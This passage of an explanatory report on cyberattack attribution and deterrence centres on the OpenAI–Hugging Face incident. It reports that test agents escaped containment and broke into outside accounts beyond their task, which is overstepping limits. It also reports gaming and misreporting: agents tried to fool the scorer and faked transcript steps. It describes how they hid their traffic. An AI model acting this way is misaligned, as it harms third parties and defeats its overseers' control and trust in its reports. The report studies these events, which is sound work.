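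Much of this detail came from the agents' own logs. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of these logs from an outside machine the agents had been using, and could then match the agents' commands with its own platform's records. The logs also contained submissions to an evaluation, which strongly suggested that somebody was testing a model. But anyone can run a public hacking test, so this narrowed the list of suspects without identifying who was responsible.

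### The borrowed sandbox

The outside machine was a sandbox hosted by Modal, a cloud computing company. A Modal customer had put a service online that ran code for anyone without requiring a password, and the agents used it to gain full control of the customer's sandbox. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports Hugging Face's later correction that an unknown third party had set up the service. Modal's own platform was not compromised.

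The sandbox hid the source of the attack, as Karen's router does for George. Anyone who followed the traffic back from Hugging Face would have reached Modal, then one of its customers, who had nothing to do with the attack. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that the agents also sent requests through short-lived tunnels and returned results through public text-sharing sites.

The agents put commands in a public dataset on Hugging Face, so they did not need their own control server. A script on the hacked machines checked the dataset every five seconds and uploaded the results there, so an analyst looking for a suspicious outside connection would have found machines at Hugging Face contacting Hugging Face.

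The sandbox was much more useful to investigators than a home router would have been, because the agents worked on it and left logs. This made the attack easier to trace than one that agents run through a covert network.

### How the evidence matched

The alert of 19 July came from OpenAI's monitoring tool, which had detected unusual activity inside the company's own network. Agents in the same type of test were gaining access they should not have had. OpenAI says these actions did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face, and its staff saw no connection at first.

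While investigating, they found an account at an outside storage service. It belonged to an uninvolved user whose login details were exposed online, and the agents had been keeping stolen data and attack tools in it. Among the files were credentials for Hugging Face. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about them on 20 July, and three things matched:

- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials, because it knew the intruder had taken them.
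- The same storage account had turned up in Hugging Face's own investigation.
- So had the name of a server that OpenAI used to supply its agents with software.

The credentials alone were not conclusive. The agents had found some Hugging Face logins in public places, where another hacker could also have found them, and OpenAI wrote only that the match made it "possible" that the two incidents were the same. The storage account's login was also exposed, so that evidence has a similar weakness. The server name is the most specific of the three clues because it belonged to OpenAI. An unrelated intruder is very unlikely to have left all three.

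Hugging Face knew about the break-in and OpenAI knew about its agents, but each needed the other's records to connect the two. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August, OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials that Hugging Face had already cancelled.

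In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) gave a more flattering account, writing that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". That was true of the activity in its own network, but OpenAI depended on Hugging Face's answers to link it to the attack there. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed the hack only well after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI had been alerted.

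The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that the two companies' first accounts also differed. OpenAI described stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. The longer reports show that these were parts of the same attack, in which the agents used exposed credentials to get write access to the platform and then published the dataset there. An admission this damaging to the company making it is strong evidence, and it is stronger still when the victim's records confirm the details.

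### If OpenAI had said nothing

Investigators would probably have reached OpenAI anyway, though more slowly. Hugging Face had the server name, and the police had a complaint. Modal and the storage service might have had records of who connected to them. The agents had also opened five customer datasets that seemed connected to two hacking benchmarks, ExploitGym and CyberGym. Few criminals would want those datasets, but a company testing an AI model might.

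If OpenAI had not come forward, it could still have claimed to be another victim, since its server had been hacked. Turla's use of Iranian servers shows that the owner of a machine may know nothing about an attack launched from it. To disprove OpenAI's claim, the police would have needed its internal test records. A US court can compel a company in California to hand over such records if they still exist.

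On 27 June, after a monitoring alert, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to the same kind of test and decided not to stop it. Without the separate alert on 19 July, they might not have discovered the company's role in the attack until much later, if at all.

No AI law obviously required OpenAI to disclose its role. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that California requires large AI developers to report safety incidents to the state only if the incidents kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The law also excludes the type of test OpenAI was running and doesn't require developers to tell the public. As of KQED's article in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases of models escaping containment. Other companies may have had no such cases or may not have disclosed them.

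Other victims might never have learned who had used their accounts. On 28 July OpenAI reported that its agents had used publicly exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four outside services, and a few more accounts in other tests. It said it was notifying the services' owners. In two of the four accounts the agents had only read data, which an owner could easily overlook. Hugging Face noticed its intruder and published what it knew, which let others compare those findings with their own evidence.

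If the model's owner had been foreign, its silence would have been more dangerous. Schneier thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately done the same thing, Americans would probably call it espionage, label the attackers as a threat group and eventually bring charges or sanctions. US investigators could not have searched the Chinese company's test records the way they searched the teenagers' homes in California in 1998, so an accident might have been recorded as a state attack.

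### An attack that nobody ordered

The four levels of attribution assume that someone in charge had a goal and that people and machines carried it out. In this case, investigators can confidently identify the machines and the company, but nobody ordered the attack.

The trail of machines runs from Hugging Face through the Modal sandbox to OpenAI's test environment. Investigators can also name the models, but that alone would have misled them. According to OpenAI, an internal research model did most of the work and GPT-5.6 Sol did some of it. OpenAI had reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards for the test, but it also sold the model to the public with fuller safeguards, so an outside analyst who recognised it would reasonably have suspected one of its many customers.

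The operator is the hardest level to identify. OpenAI's staff started the test, chose the task and supplied the tools, but they told the agents to solve hacking exercises, not to break into another company. The best evidence of what the agents did comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three researchers, from the AI evaluation group METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left on a message board they were not supposed to have.

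Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent acted as a coordinator. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that could be traced back to it. It was the closest thing to an operator in this case, but calling it the mastermind would overstate its role, because it organised several projects to cheat on the test and the attack grew out of one of them.

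From the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues also concluded that the agents had probably attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI and Hugging Face had both concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers, which fitted the datasets the agents had opened. But many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct answers without Hugging Face. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly, though it didn't make that check.

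Both companies drew a plausible but wrong conclusion from the agents' choice of targets, which is normally one of the better clues to motive. The agents' written reasoning was more informative, and investigators almost never have anything like it for a human hacker. It also showed that some agents recognised the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway, which rules out the most innocent explanation.

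This evidence has its own problems. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say its redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions. The agents that produced the transcripts had also researched ways to falsify them. About 7% of the transcripts checked contained a faked step, but all the fakes were small. They were meant for the scorer, and would also have fooled an investigator relying on the same logs. In earlier attribution cases, forged evidence came from people who wanted to hide from investigators.

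At the organisation level the answer is OpenAI, and no state was behind the attack.

### Who is liable?

Criminal law is hard to apply to an attack that nobody ordered. Schneier asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compares the case to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the internet in 1988 and led to a conviction. But Robert Morris released his program to get into other people's computers, while OpenAI was trying to contain its agents. Prosecutors would have to show that somebody at OpenAI intended the unauthorised access. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent".

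Some critics think that talk of rogue agents understates the company's responsibility. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that switching off safeguards was a human decision. That decision can be attributed to people in the ordinary way, even though the attack cannot.

State authorities have concentrated on that kind of decision. In early August, fifteen Republican attorneys general, led by Iowa's, demanded that OpenAI preserve its evidence (Park, *15 Republican State Attorneys General Issue Preservation Demand to OpenAI*, 2026). The demand matters for attribution as well as liability because the agents' logs are the only full record of what happened. Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*,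 2026). In September, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (Shopifreaks, 2026) reported that California's attorney general had also opened an investigation. OpenAI had signed a binding agreement on security when California cleared its restructuring the year before.

*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes the fifteen states' allegation that the model operated without adequate safeguards or oversight. The allegation could hold even if nobody ordered the attack and the agents had no motive. It depends largely on what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand, so the alert they received on 27 June may matter more in court than the evidence that identified the company on 20 July.

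## Can attackers be deterred when attribution is uncertain?

State authorities could subpoena OpenAI because it is an American company, but most government hackers work in countries that won't extradite them. Governments therefore try to discourage their attacks in advance. Deterrence by punishment threatens the attacker with harm in return, and it works only if the attacker expects to be identified. Deterrence by denial makes attacks fail regardless of who attempts them.

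### The arithmetic of punishment

Suppose George expects to gain an amount G from an intrusion. Punishment deters him if

p × q × R > G

where p is the chance that investigators correctly blame him, q is the chance that a government or court then responds, and R is what the response costs him. Say the gain is $2 million, the chance of correct blame is 50%, the chance of a response is 40%, and the response would cost him $5 million. His expected punishment is 0.5 × 0.4 × $5 million = $1 million, so he attacks. To stop him, the response would have to cost more than $10 million. If AI agents and hijacked routers cut the chance of correct blame to 10%, it would have to cost more than $50 million.

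In this formula, doubling the chance of blame has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Research on ordinary crime suggests otherwise, and Nagin, in *Deterrence*, concludes that the certainty of getting caught discourages crime more than the severity of the punishment. If hackers are like other offenders, harsher penalties are a poor substitute for better attribution. But this evidence is about people who decide for themselves whether to break the law, and an officer who hacks on orders doesn't make that decision.

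### Do bigger attacks leave a clearer trail?

Jon Lindsay's article *Tipping the Scales* (2015) argues that attackers are more likely to be correctly identified when the stakes are higher. An attacker who wants to sabotage a power grid has to study particular equipment, test tools against it and keep access for months. This takes people and servers, and the attacker can make a mistake at any step. The victim's government will also investigate a blackout far more thoroughly than a stolen password, which is partly why small attacks stay anonymous. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) summarises Lindsay as concluding that deterrence works for high-value targets and defence is the better investment for the rest.

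Valeriano and Jensen's *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* examined cyber actions from 2000 to 2016 and found few that sought a dramatic, decisive effect. Deterrence is one possible reason, but states may also have found such effects hard to achieve or spying more useful.

Stuxnet doesn't fit Lindsay's argument well. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, recount that Iran blamed its failing centrifuges on bad parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage for more than a year. The stakes were very high, yet Iran didn't know it had been attacked. Outside researchers discovered the program only because it had spread to computers around the world.

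AI agents weaken the first half of Lindsay's argument, which depends on serious attacks taking a lot of work. BOSSAI's lone operator could attack hundreds of organisations and had no colleagues who might leak files. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) adds that analysts often recognise a group by its techniques, and that different groups' techniques may converge as they adopt AI agents. It tests whether agents imitating particular groups leave patterns that an analyst can tell apart.

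The second half holds up better, because a government that suffers a blackout will still investigate it thoroughly. Investigators can use AI too, as Hugging Face did, and agents still need servers, relays and money.

An attacker who splits a large gain into small attacks is harder to deter. Suppose George's agents steal $20,000 from each of 500 companies. He gains $10 million, but no single victim has lost enough to justify a serious investigation. Without agents, he would need a large team to break into that many companies. Lindsay's argument applies to this total only if somebody can see that the thefts are connected, and an AI provider or a large network company is more likely to see that than any victim.

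### How one attacker shields the others

The formula so far has only one suspect. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, who are game theorists, built a model with several, in which each attacker's behaviour changes how suspicious the others look:

1. Chance gives one of several potential attackers an opportunity. That attacker knows what an attack would be worth to it and decides whether to go ahead.
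2. The defender receives a signal, which stands for everything it knows about the incident, such as the targets, the servers and the style of the code. The signal can be a false alarm when nobody attacked, it can miss a real attack, or it can point to the wrong attacker.
3. The defender combines the signal with how often it expects each suspect to attack, and works out the chance that each is guilty.
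4. The defender retaliates against a suspect if that chance is high enough. It gains from punishing the guilty party and loses from punishing an innocent one. If the gain is a quarter of what a mistake adds to the cost, it retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure.

One country's attacks can make it harder to deter another's, as an example with invented numbers shows. Countries A and B both attack the same defender, and a certain kind of code appears in 80% of B's attacks and 20% of A's. If both attack equally often, an attack containing the code has an 80% chance of coming from B, and the defender retaliates. If A starts attacking three times as often, that chance falls to 0.8 / (0.8 + 3 × 0.2), or 57%, and the defender holds back. B can then attack without retaliation, even though its attacks leave the same evidence as before.

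B then attacks more, which makes A look less suspicious. The process doesn't go on forever, because suspicion depends on how often the countries attack relative to each other. If B also triples its attacks, the code again points to B with 80% certainty. The model always settles at a single level of attacks, which is higher than before A became more aggressive. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*, Baliga says that once the United States expects Russian attacks, China or even France could hack it and Russia would get the blame.

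The model also predicts that attackers will imitate groups that are aggressive and easy to recognise, which fits the Russian officers who copied North Korean code in their attack on the 2018 Olympics. Covert networks may protect attackers in the same way. China-linked groups use these networks so heavily that an attacker from elsewhere who comes in through a hijacked router benefits from the suspicion that already falls on China.

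The US Defense Department's 2018 cyber strategy concentrated on China and Russia. Baliga and colleagues suggest, based on their model, that a government should direct extra retaliation at the adversaries it can most easily deter, who may not be the most aggressive. An adversary is easier to deter if its attacks are easy to attribute or if it responds strongly to a small increase in risk.

### When better attribution backfires

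It seems obvious that better attribution should mean better deterrence. In the model this is true of some improvements and false of others.

| Change in what the defender can see | Effect on attacks |
|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | Fewer attacks |
| Catching attacks it used to miss, when the culprit is clear | Fewer attacks |
| Missing an attack altogether where it used to suspect the wrong party | Fewer attacks |
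| Catching attacks it used to miss, when they look like someone else's | Can mean more attacks |
| Finding rare, conclusive proof against a suspect it already punishes on weaker evidence | Can mean more attacks |

False alarms weaken deterrence because an attacker compares its chance of punishment if it attacks with its chance if it doesn't. A country that expects to be blamed 30% of the time when guilty and 10% when innocent raises its risk of blame by only 20 percentage points if it attacks. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to hack its voter database, but it was a test by hackers whom the party's Michigan branch had hired. Confusion like this makes a government slower to respond to real attacks.

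Baliga and colleagues illustrate the first kind of backfire with Iran as the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia as possible attackers. Initially, Iran fails to detect a third of each country's attacks. When it does detect an attack, it receives one of two signals. One always indicates Saudi Arabia, and the other usually indicates Israel. Iran is sure enough to retaliate after either signal, so Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at half.

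Iran then gets better at detection and catches every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss now look Saudi. A signal pointing to Saudi Arabia, which used to be certain, is now correct only 38% of the time, so Iran stops retaliating after it. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking at every opportunity, and some of the extra attacks look Israeli. Iran's confidence in a signal pointing to Israel therefore falls from 76% to 62%, below the 75% it needs to retaliate, and it stops retaliating altogether. Israel and Saudi Arabia now both attack whenever they can.

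A tool that recognises traffic from hijacked consumer routers would catch many intrusions that victims now miss, but hundreds of groups may share those routers. If analysts assign the new detections to whichever group they already associate with the network, their evidence against that group becomes less reliable. They can avoid this by recording "an unknown tenant of this network", though that is less satisfying to announce.

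A piece of code that only North Korea uses illustrates the second kind of backfire. Before US analysts know about the code, they treat any attack from North Korean servers as probably North Korean, and the government often retaliates. Once they know about it, an attack without the code seems more likely to be a false alarm, so the government retaliates less after such attacks. In the model, the code appears in only a quarter of attacks, and North Korea goes from attacking at one in four opportunities to one in three. A government that insists on conclusive proof can therefore face more attacks.

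The National Interest's *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* concludes that it can be better not to detect an attack if nobody can attribute it. That holds only for retaliation, because the model leaves out the victim's ability to remove a detected intruder and warn others. The result also depends on attackers knowing how good the defender's evidence is. Baliga and colleagues acknowledge that secretly improving that evidence can only help the defender, which gives intelligence agencies another reason not to reveal a source such as the Dutch camera in Moscow.

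*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) argues that AI agents are no more anonymous than people, and that attributing their actions is hard because different parties hold the evidence, as Hugging Face and OpenAI did. It calls for a protocol that would let a victim send its record of an agent's behaviour to the responsible AI company, which could quickly match the record to the session that produced it. This might help deter attacks, since it would identify more attackers without adding suspicion of the wrong ones, unless the agent was running on a stolen key. It would not help when the attacker runs an open-weight model on private hardware.

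### When a victim does better to say nothing

Baliga and colleagues assume that a defender who knows the culprit always gains something by retaliating. Edwards and colleagues drop this assumption in their "blame game". In their model, an attacker is vulnerable to blame if exposure or a counterattack would hurt it, and the victim may or may not know whether the attacker is vulnerable.

A victim that knows its attacker is vulnerable should always blame it. If the attacker is known not to be vulnerable, an accusation without any follow-up only makes the victim look weak, so the victim should stay silent unless silence would do it more harm, for example because the public is angry. When Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building, Syria almost certainly knew who had done it but did not immediately accuse anyone.

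A victim that doesn't know the attacker's type has to go by its estimate of the chance that the attacker is vulnerable. It should blame the attacker if that chance exceeds

(C − n) / (g + C)

where C is the cost of blaming an attacker it can't hurt, n is the cost of staying silent, and g is the gain from blaming one it can hurt. With invented values of 6, 1 and 4, the threshold is 5/10, or 50%. If public anger raises the cost of silence from 1 to 4, the threshold falls to 20%. A government may therefore accuse another state because voters demand it, on the same evidence that would have kept it quiet a month earlier. Edwards and colleagues think that this happened after Russia stole the Democratic Party's emails in 2016. The Obama administration blamed Russia publicly, although Obama himself doubted that shaming would work.

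Even perfect attribution won't deter an attacker that nobody can hurt. In the first formula, q or R is close to zero for such an attacker, so the product would be too small even if p were 100%. The victim can only limit the damage or make it politically easier to do nothing.

Delay also weakens the threat of retaliation. *Extending the ‘Attribution Problem’* argues that retaliation has to be timely, clear and proportionate, but that judging an attacker's culpability is slow because cyberattacks work indirectly and in several stages. France formally blamed Russia for the attack on TV5Monde ten years after it happened, when few officers would still have been in the same post.

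### What happened after governments responded

The best evidence that criminal charges change behaviour comes from China. The US indicted five Chinese army officers in 2014. The *Washington Post* reported in 2015 that Chinese theft had waned, and in 2016 that a security company had found a steep drop in economic espionage. Edwards and colleagues cite this reporting and suggest that the drop shows China was vulnerable to exposure, but they also say the charges may have had little effect on the officers or their government.

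Both views are defensible, because several other things changed at the time. Presidents Obama and Xi agreed in September 2015 not to support commercial hacking, and China reorganised its army soon afterwards. Hackers who had read about their own mistakes may have learned to hide better, which would reduce detected intrusions without reducing real ones. Even on the optimistic reading, the drop was in the theft of business secrets, and it did not lead to lasting restraint in Chinese hacking generally.

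Charges did less to restrain Russian military intelligence. US prosecutors charged officers of Unit 26165 in 2018, and by 2022 the unit was using the Moobot routers. They charged officers of Unit 74455 in 2020, and ESET attributes destructive attacks in 2022, 2024 and 2025 to that unit. The units did not stop, though nobody knows how many attacks they would have carried out without the charges.

Charges do work on people the police can reach. Italian police arrested Xu Zewei in Milan over the Hafnium case. Uren reports that in early September 2026 Australian police arrested two men near Perth, aged 21 and 23, whom they accuse of breaking into widely used open-source software projects. Young men in a Perth suburb face a high p, a high q and a large R, whereas an officer in Moscow who never travels west gives up little more than holidays there.

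The US Treasury sanctioned Integrity Technology Group in January 2025, less than four months after the FBI disrupted its Raptor Train network. The sanctions block any assets it has in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with it. A company with shareholders and foreign suppliers should be easier to hurt than a ministry, but sanctions matter less to a firm whose most important customers are Chinese state bodies. They also didn't deter its competitor QTFY, which, according to Lee, scanned an American election system without success as late as June 2026.

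These responses are mild, and mild responses can weaken deterrence in a model by Baliga and colleagues. Giving the defender a stronger weapon always improves deterrence in the model, but giving it a weaker one can make deterrence worse. A defender unsure of the culprit is tempted to use the weaker weapon where it would otherwise have used the stronger one, and attackers anticipate this. Indictments and symbolic sanctions might have this effect if they replace harsher measures, but not if the government would never have done more. The model leaves out the wider dangers of escalation, so it is a poor guide to how harsh a response should be.

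### Making attacks fail

Joseph Nye's article *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* lists four ways of discouraging attacks: punishment, denial, entanglement and norms. Entanglement means that an attack would also hurt the attacker, as it might if a country damaged banks that hold its own money. Nye argues that uncertainty about who attacked seriously hinders only punishment.

Multiplying the gain by the chance of success adds denial to the first formula. George expected to gain $2 million and to lose $1 million in punishment. If better defences cut his chance of success to 40%, his expected gain falls to $800,000 and he is better off not attacking, even though the defender has learned nothing about him.

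Agents make denial harder because the attacker loses little from a failed attempt. The agent in Unit 42's case switched to other software when its first attack failed. An organisation that fixes its flaws protects itself, but the agent moves to the next address on its list. Denial deters such an attacker only if most possible targets are well defended.

Many US water utilities are not well defended. Uren notes that the United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of which serve fewer than 10,000 people. After Iranian hackers attacked water utilities, the US cybersecurity agency advised taking the devices off the open internet and setting strong passwords. A pilot project in Texas that began in the late summer of 2026 gives utilities free tools from a dozen companies, but no money for repairs or for staff to use the tools.

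### Taking networks away

Disruption lies between punishment and denial. Investigators take away the attackers' relays, which requires them to identify the machines but not the people controlling them. The FBI could shut down the KV botnet without publicly naming the individuals who operated it.

Uren cites Lumen's finding that the JDY botnet, a sister network of the KV botnet, has more than doubled in size since the FBI's operation in late 2023. JDY might have grown without the operation, and a larger network doesn't necessarily carry more attacks, but the growth does show that the takedown did not discourage whoever builds these networks. Uren describes a cycle in which one side disrupts the networks and the other rebuilds them.

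The cycle of takedown and rebuilding hurts attackers more when takedowns come sooner. Suppose a builder needs six months to replace a lost network. The KV botnet ran for at least 22 months before the FBI disrupted it, and at that rate attackers have a working network for 22 of every 28 months, or 79% of the time. Raptor Train ran for 52 months, which would give them one 90% of the time. To leave attackers without a network half the time, investigators would have to shut each one down within six months of its start. This estimate is optimistic because a builder can run two networks at once and lose only one.

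A group can also keep the data its network collected after the network is taken down. QTFY's scanner had filled a database with nearly a decade of information about systems on the internet. The group consulted it when it had a particular victim in mind or when someone published a new flaw. Seizing the domains stopped the scanning, but the group presumably still has the database.

Frequent takedowns are still worthwhile. They cost the builder money and force changes, which give investigators new mistakes to find, as happened when researchers followed LapDogs to its new servers. They also don't depend on fear of punishment. Their main weakness is that three well-publicised operations in under three years have not persuaded Chinese contractors to leave the business.

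### Private hackers and other people's routers

In August 2026 the Trump administration decided to recruit private companies to hack cybercriminals. A few weeks later Qilin, a Russian-speaking gang that sells ransomware to other criminals, briefly published 6.3 gigabytes of files that it said came from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives. The files included names and phone numbers of people under investigation. Uren argues for the policy on the grounds that it adds capacity. Uren thinks it would have been inconceivable before August for the FBI or the US military's Cyber Command to hit back at Qilin, because both had more pressing work.

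In the formula, the policy raises q, the chance of a response, for gangs that had little to fear. It also works better against extortionists than spies, because a gang that wants a ransom has to announce itself. But the memo doesn't explain how the government will choose among possible operations, and a name on a ransom note doesn't prove who carried out the attack. Sandworm has disguised destructive attacks as ransomware, and a gang could blame a rival in the hope that American companies would attack that rival.

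Even a correctly identified gang may be using somebody else's machines. In 1998, when the Pentagon suspected Iraq of the Solar Sunrise break-ins, the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The team found only a room full of servers through which teenagers had routed their attacks, according to an earlier draft of Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019).

Covert networks can route attacks through devices in thousands of homes. Suppose a company lists 200 devices that it believes relayed a gang's attacks and is 95% sure about each. About ten are probably mistakes, but the other 190 may belong to people who have done nothing except keep an old router. Wiping a device could cut off a household's phone line or a small clinic's internet connection, while the gang moves to another exit node within minutes. More certainty about the device wouldn't reduce this harm, because its owner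 could still be innocent.

The FBI limited the damage in the KV case by getting a court's permission and using a command that uninfected routers would ignore. Seizing QTFY's domains was even less intrusive, because the government did not have to access the hijacked devices. But those routers may stay infected, and somebody else could take them over, as the GRU did with Moobot.

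## What do law and norms ask of a state that assigns blame?

The FBI needed only a US court's permission to clean hijacked routers in American homes, and it could have got that permission no matter who had infected them. But a government that blames another state is making a claim under international law, which has its own test for whose acts count as a state's and limits how the victim may respond. International law gives much less guidance on how sure the victim must be or whether it must show anyone its evidence.

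### Whose acts count as a state's

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed a set of articles on when states are responsible for breaking international law. Governments never turned the articles into a treaty, but courts treat most of them as binding custom. A state is responsible for an act only if the act is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Many lawyers doubt that international law forbids spying as such, so a government might prove that another state read its email and still have no legal claim. It would have a much stronger claim after an attack that cut off heating in winter.

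Legal responsibility is easiest to establish when an organ of the state, such as a ministry, an army unit or an intelligence service, carried out the operation. Whatever Unit 26165 does in its official role is Russia's act, and the victim doesn't have to prove that the Russian government ordered it.

A company's conduct can also count as the state's when the company is using public power that the country's law gives it. The Commission's example is a railway company with police powers, whose policing is the state's act but whose ticket sales are not. The Commission calls this a narrow category. Hacking contractors probably fall outside it, because a contract to supply software or stolen email isn't a grant of public authority.

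Most hackers for hire come under Article 8 instead. A private person's conduct is the state's act if that person was in fact following the state's instructions, or acting under its direction or control. The Commission's commentary, reprinted in part in ICRC's *International Law Commission Report*, uses a case from the 1980s to discuss how much control is enough. The International Court of Justice found that the United States had paid, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and had helped to choose their targets. The court still held that the contras' abuses were not American acts, because the United States had not had "effective control" of the operations in which they committed them.

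In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test, "overall control", for organised armed groups. In 2007 the International Court of Justice rejected that test for questions of state responsibility and kept its own stricter one.

The international lawyer Kubo Mačák, writing about hacking, argues that instructions, direction and control are three separate standards under Article 8. If he is right, a victim needs to prove only one of them. An instruction is probably the easiest to document, since it might be a contract, a chat message or a prompt typed into an agent framework.

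### A contractor with several customers

QTFY, the Nanjing group behind the QTRouter relays, had customers in China's security ministry, in its army and outside the government. Suppose investigators find that someone broke into a laboratory through those relays. If a ministry officer logged in and did it, the break-in was China's act regardless of QTFY's part in it. If QTFY's own staff did it because the ministry had asked for that laboratory's files, the instruction makes it China's act under Article 8.

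If the staff broke in on their own initiative and looked for a buyer afterwards, as i-Soon sometimes did, the break-in probably wasn't China's act. A state can take on a private act by acknowledging and adopting it. The International Court of Justice found that Iran did this after militants occupied the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. A ministry that quietly buys stolen files hasn't acknowledged the theft. State funding for the network isn't enough either, since the United States did far more for the contras and the Court still didn't attribute their abuses to it.

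A lawyer trying to show that a state is responsible has to prove less than a prosecutor in one respect. All Chinese ministries and army units belong to the same state, so it doesn't matter which of them used the network. Suppose a contractor's network has ten equally likely customers, and nine are state bodies. The chance that any particular agency was responsible is only 10%, but the chance that the state was responsible is 90%. The more private customers the contractor has, the weaker this inference becomes.

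### An AI agent that goes beyond its instructions

Under Article 7, an organ's conduct in its official capacity is the state's act even if the organ broke its instructions. The Commission relies on the Caire case, in which two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French citizen, took him to a barracks and shot him. An arbitration commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had used their status and the means that came with it. Spain justified such a rule in 1898 by arguing that victims could otherwise seldom prove whether an official had acted on orders. The same argument applies to AI agents, since their instructions are usually stored on the operator's own machine.

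The articles refer to organs, persons and entities, and no international court has decided where an AI agent fits. The simplest view is that the agent is a tool, so its conduct is the conduct of whoever runs it. If so, an army unit can't escape responsibility by showing that it told its agents to leave hospitals alone. Showing that nobody wanted the result may not help either, because the Commission made the relevance of intent depend on the particular obligation. It also preferred the French word *fait* to *acte* because *acte* seems to imply that the actor intended the legal consequences.

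The conduct of contractors' agents is harder to attribute to a state, because Article 7 doesn't cover private companies without public authority. According to the Commission's commentary, Article 8 covers only conduct that was an integral part of an operation the state directed or controlled, not peripheral conduct that escaped the state's control.

| Who ran the agents | What the agents did | Is it the state's act? |
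|---|---|---|
| An army unit | Attacked a hospital against orders | Yes |
| A contractor that a ministry had told to break into a laboratory | Broke into the laboratory | Yes |
| The same contractor | Also attacked an unrelated hospital | Probably not, unless the ministry effectively controlled the operation |
| A private company testing its models | Attacked another company, as in the Hugging Face case | No, though the state may have duties of its own |

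A ministry that wants to avoid responsibility has a reason to hire a contractor, set a vague goal and let the contractor's AI agents choose the victims. Investigators who recovered the agents' files could then prove who the contractor was but still find no state instruction to attack anyone in particular.

### The UN norms

Besides the law, there are eleven voluntary norms for the use of information technology. Experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on them in 2015, and the UN General Assembly called on all states to follow them. In 2021, a second group of experts, from 25 governments, explained how states should apply each one. Three of the norms are relevant to assigning blame.

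A state that suffers an incident should consider all relevant information before it blames anyone. The 2021 UN expert group listed the incident's technical features, its scale and impact, the wider context, and what the states concerned have learned by consulting each other. The 2015 group had also agreed that an operation's origin in a state's territory or infrastructure may not be enough to attribute it to that state. The same caution applies when an attack is traced to a home router, and it would have helped Pentagon officials in 1998, when traffic came through the United Arab Emirates.

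States should also not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts. They should respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack, including requests to stop malicious activity coming from their own territory.

Suppose George's agents attack a German hospital through Karen's router in Arkansas. Germany should notify the United States, which should acknowledge the message. Doing so doesn't mean agreeing with it. The United States should also help establish what happened and take reasonable, feasible steps to stop the traffic, perhaps by asking Karen's internet provider to contact her or getting a court order like the one in the KV botnet case. It would not have to monitor everybody's traffic, and the 2021 group wrote that relaying an attack does not by itself make a state responsible for it. A country without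 the staff to respond can ask others for help.

The norm on territory covers internationally wrongful acts, which normally only states can commit, so Germany might have to know that a state was behind George before it could invoke the norm to find out who George was. The 2021 group eased this problem by asking the notified state to help work out whether a wrongful act had occurred. The norm on requests for help avoids the problem because it applies whoever the attacker is, but it covers only critical infrastructure.

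It is also unclear when a state "knowingly" allows something. A specific notice about Karen's address clearly gives the United States knowledge. An advisory that thousands of unnamed American routers are relaying attacks may not, though a government that signed the advisory can hardly claim it knew nothing. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court held Albania responsible for mines in its waters because it knew, or must have known, about them and warned nobody, but a state's servers and routers are much harder to watch than a narrow strait.

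France, Germany and the Netherlands think a similar legal duty exists for computer networks, while Britain and Israel have doubted that states have yet accepted one.

### Does the accuser have to show its evidence?

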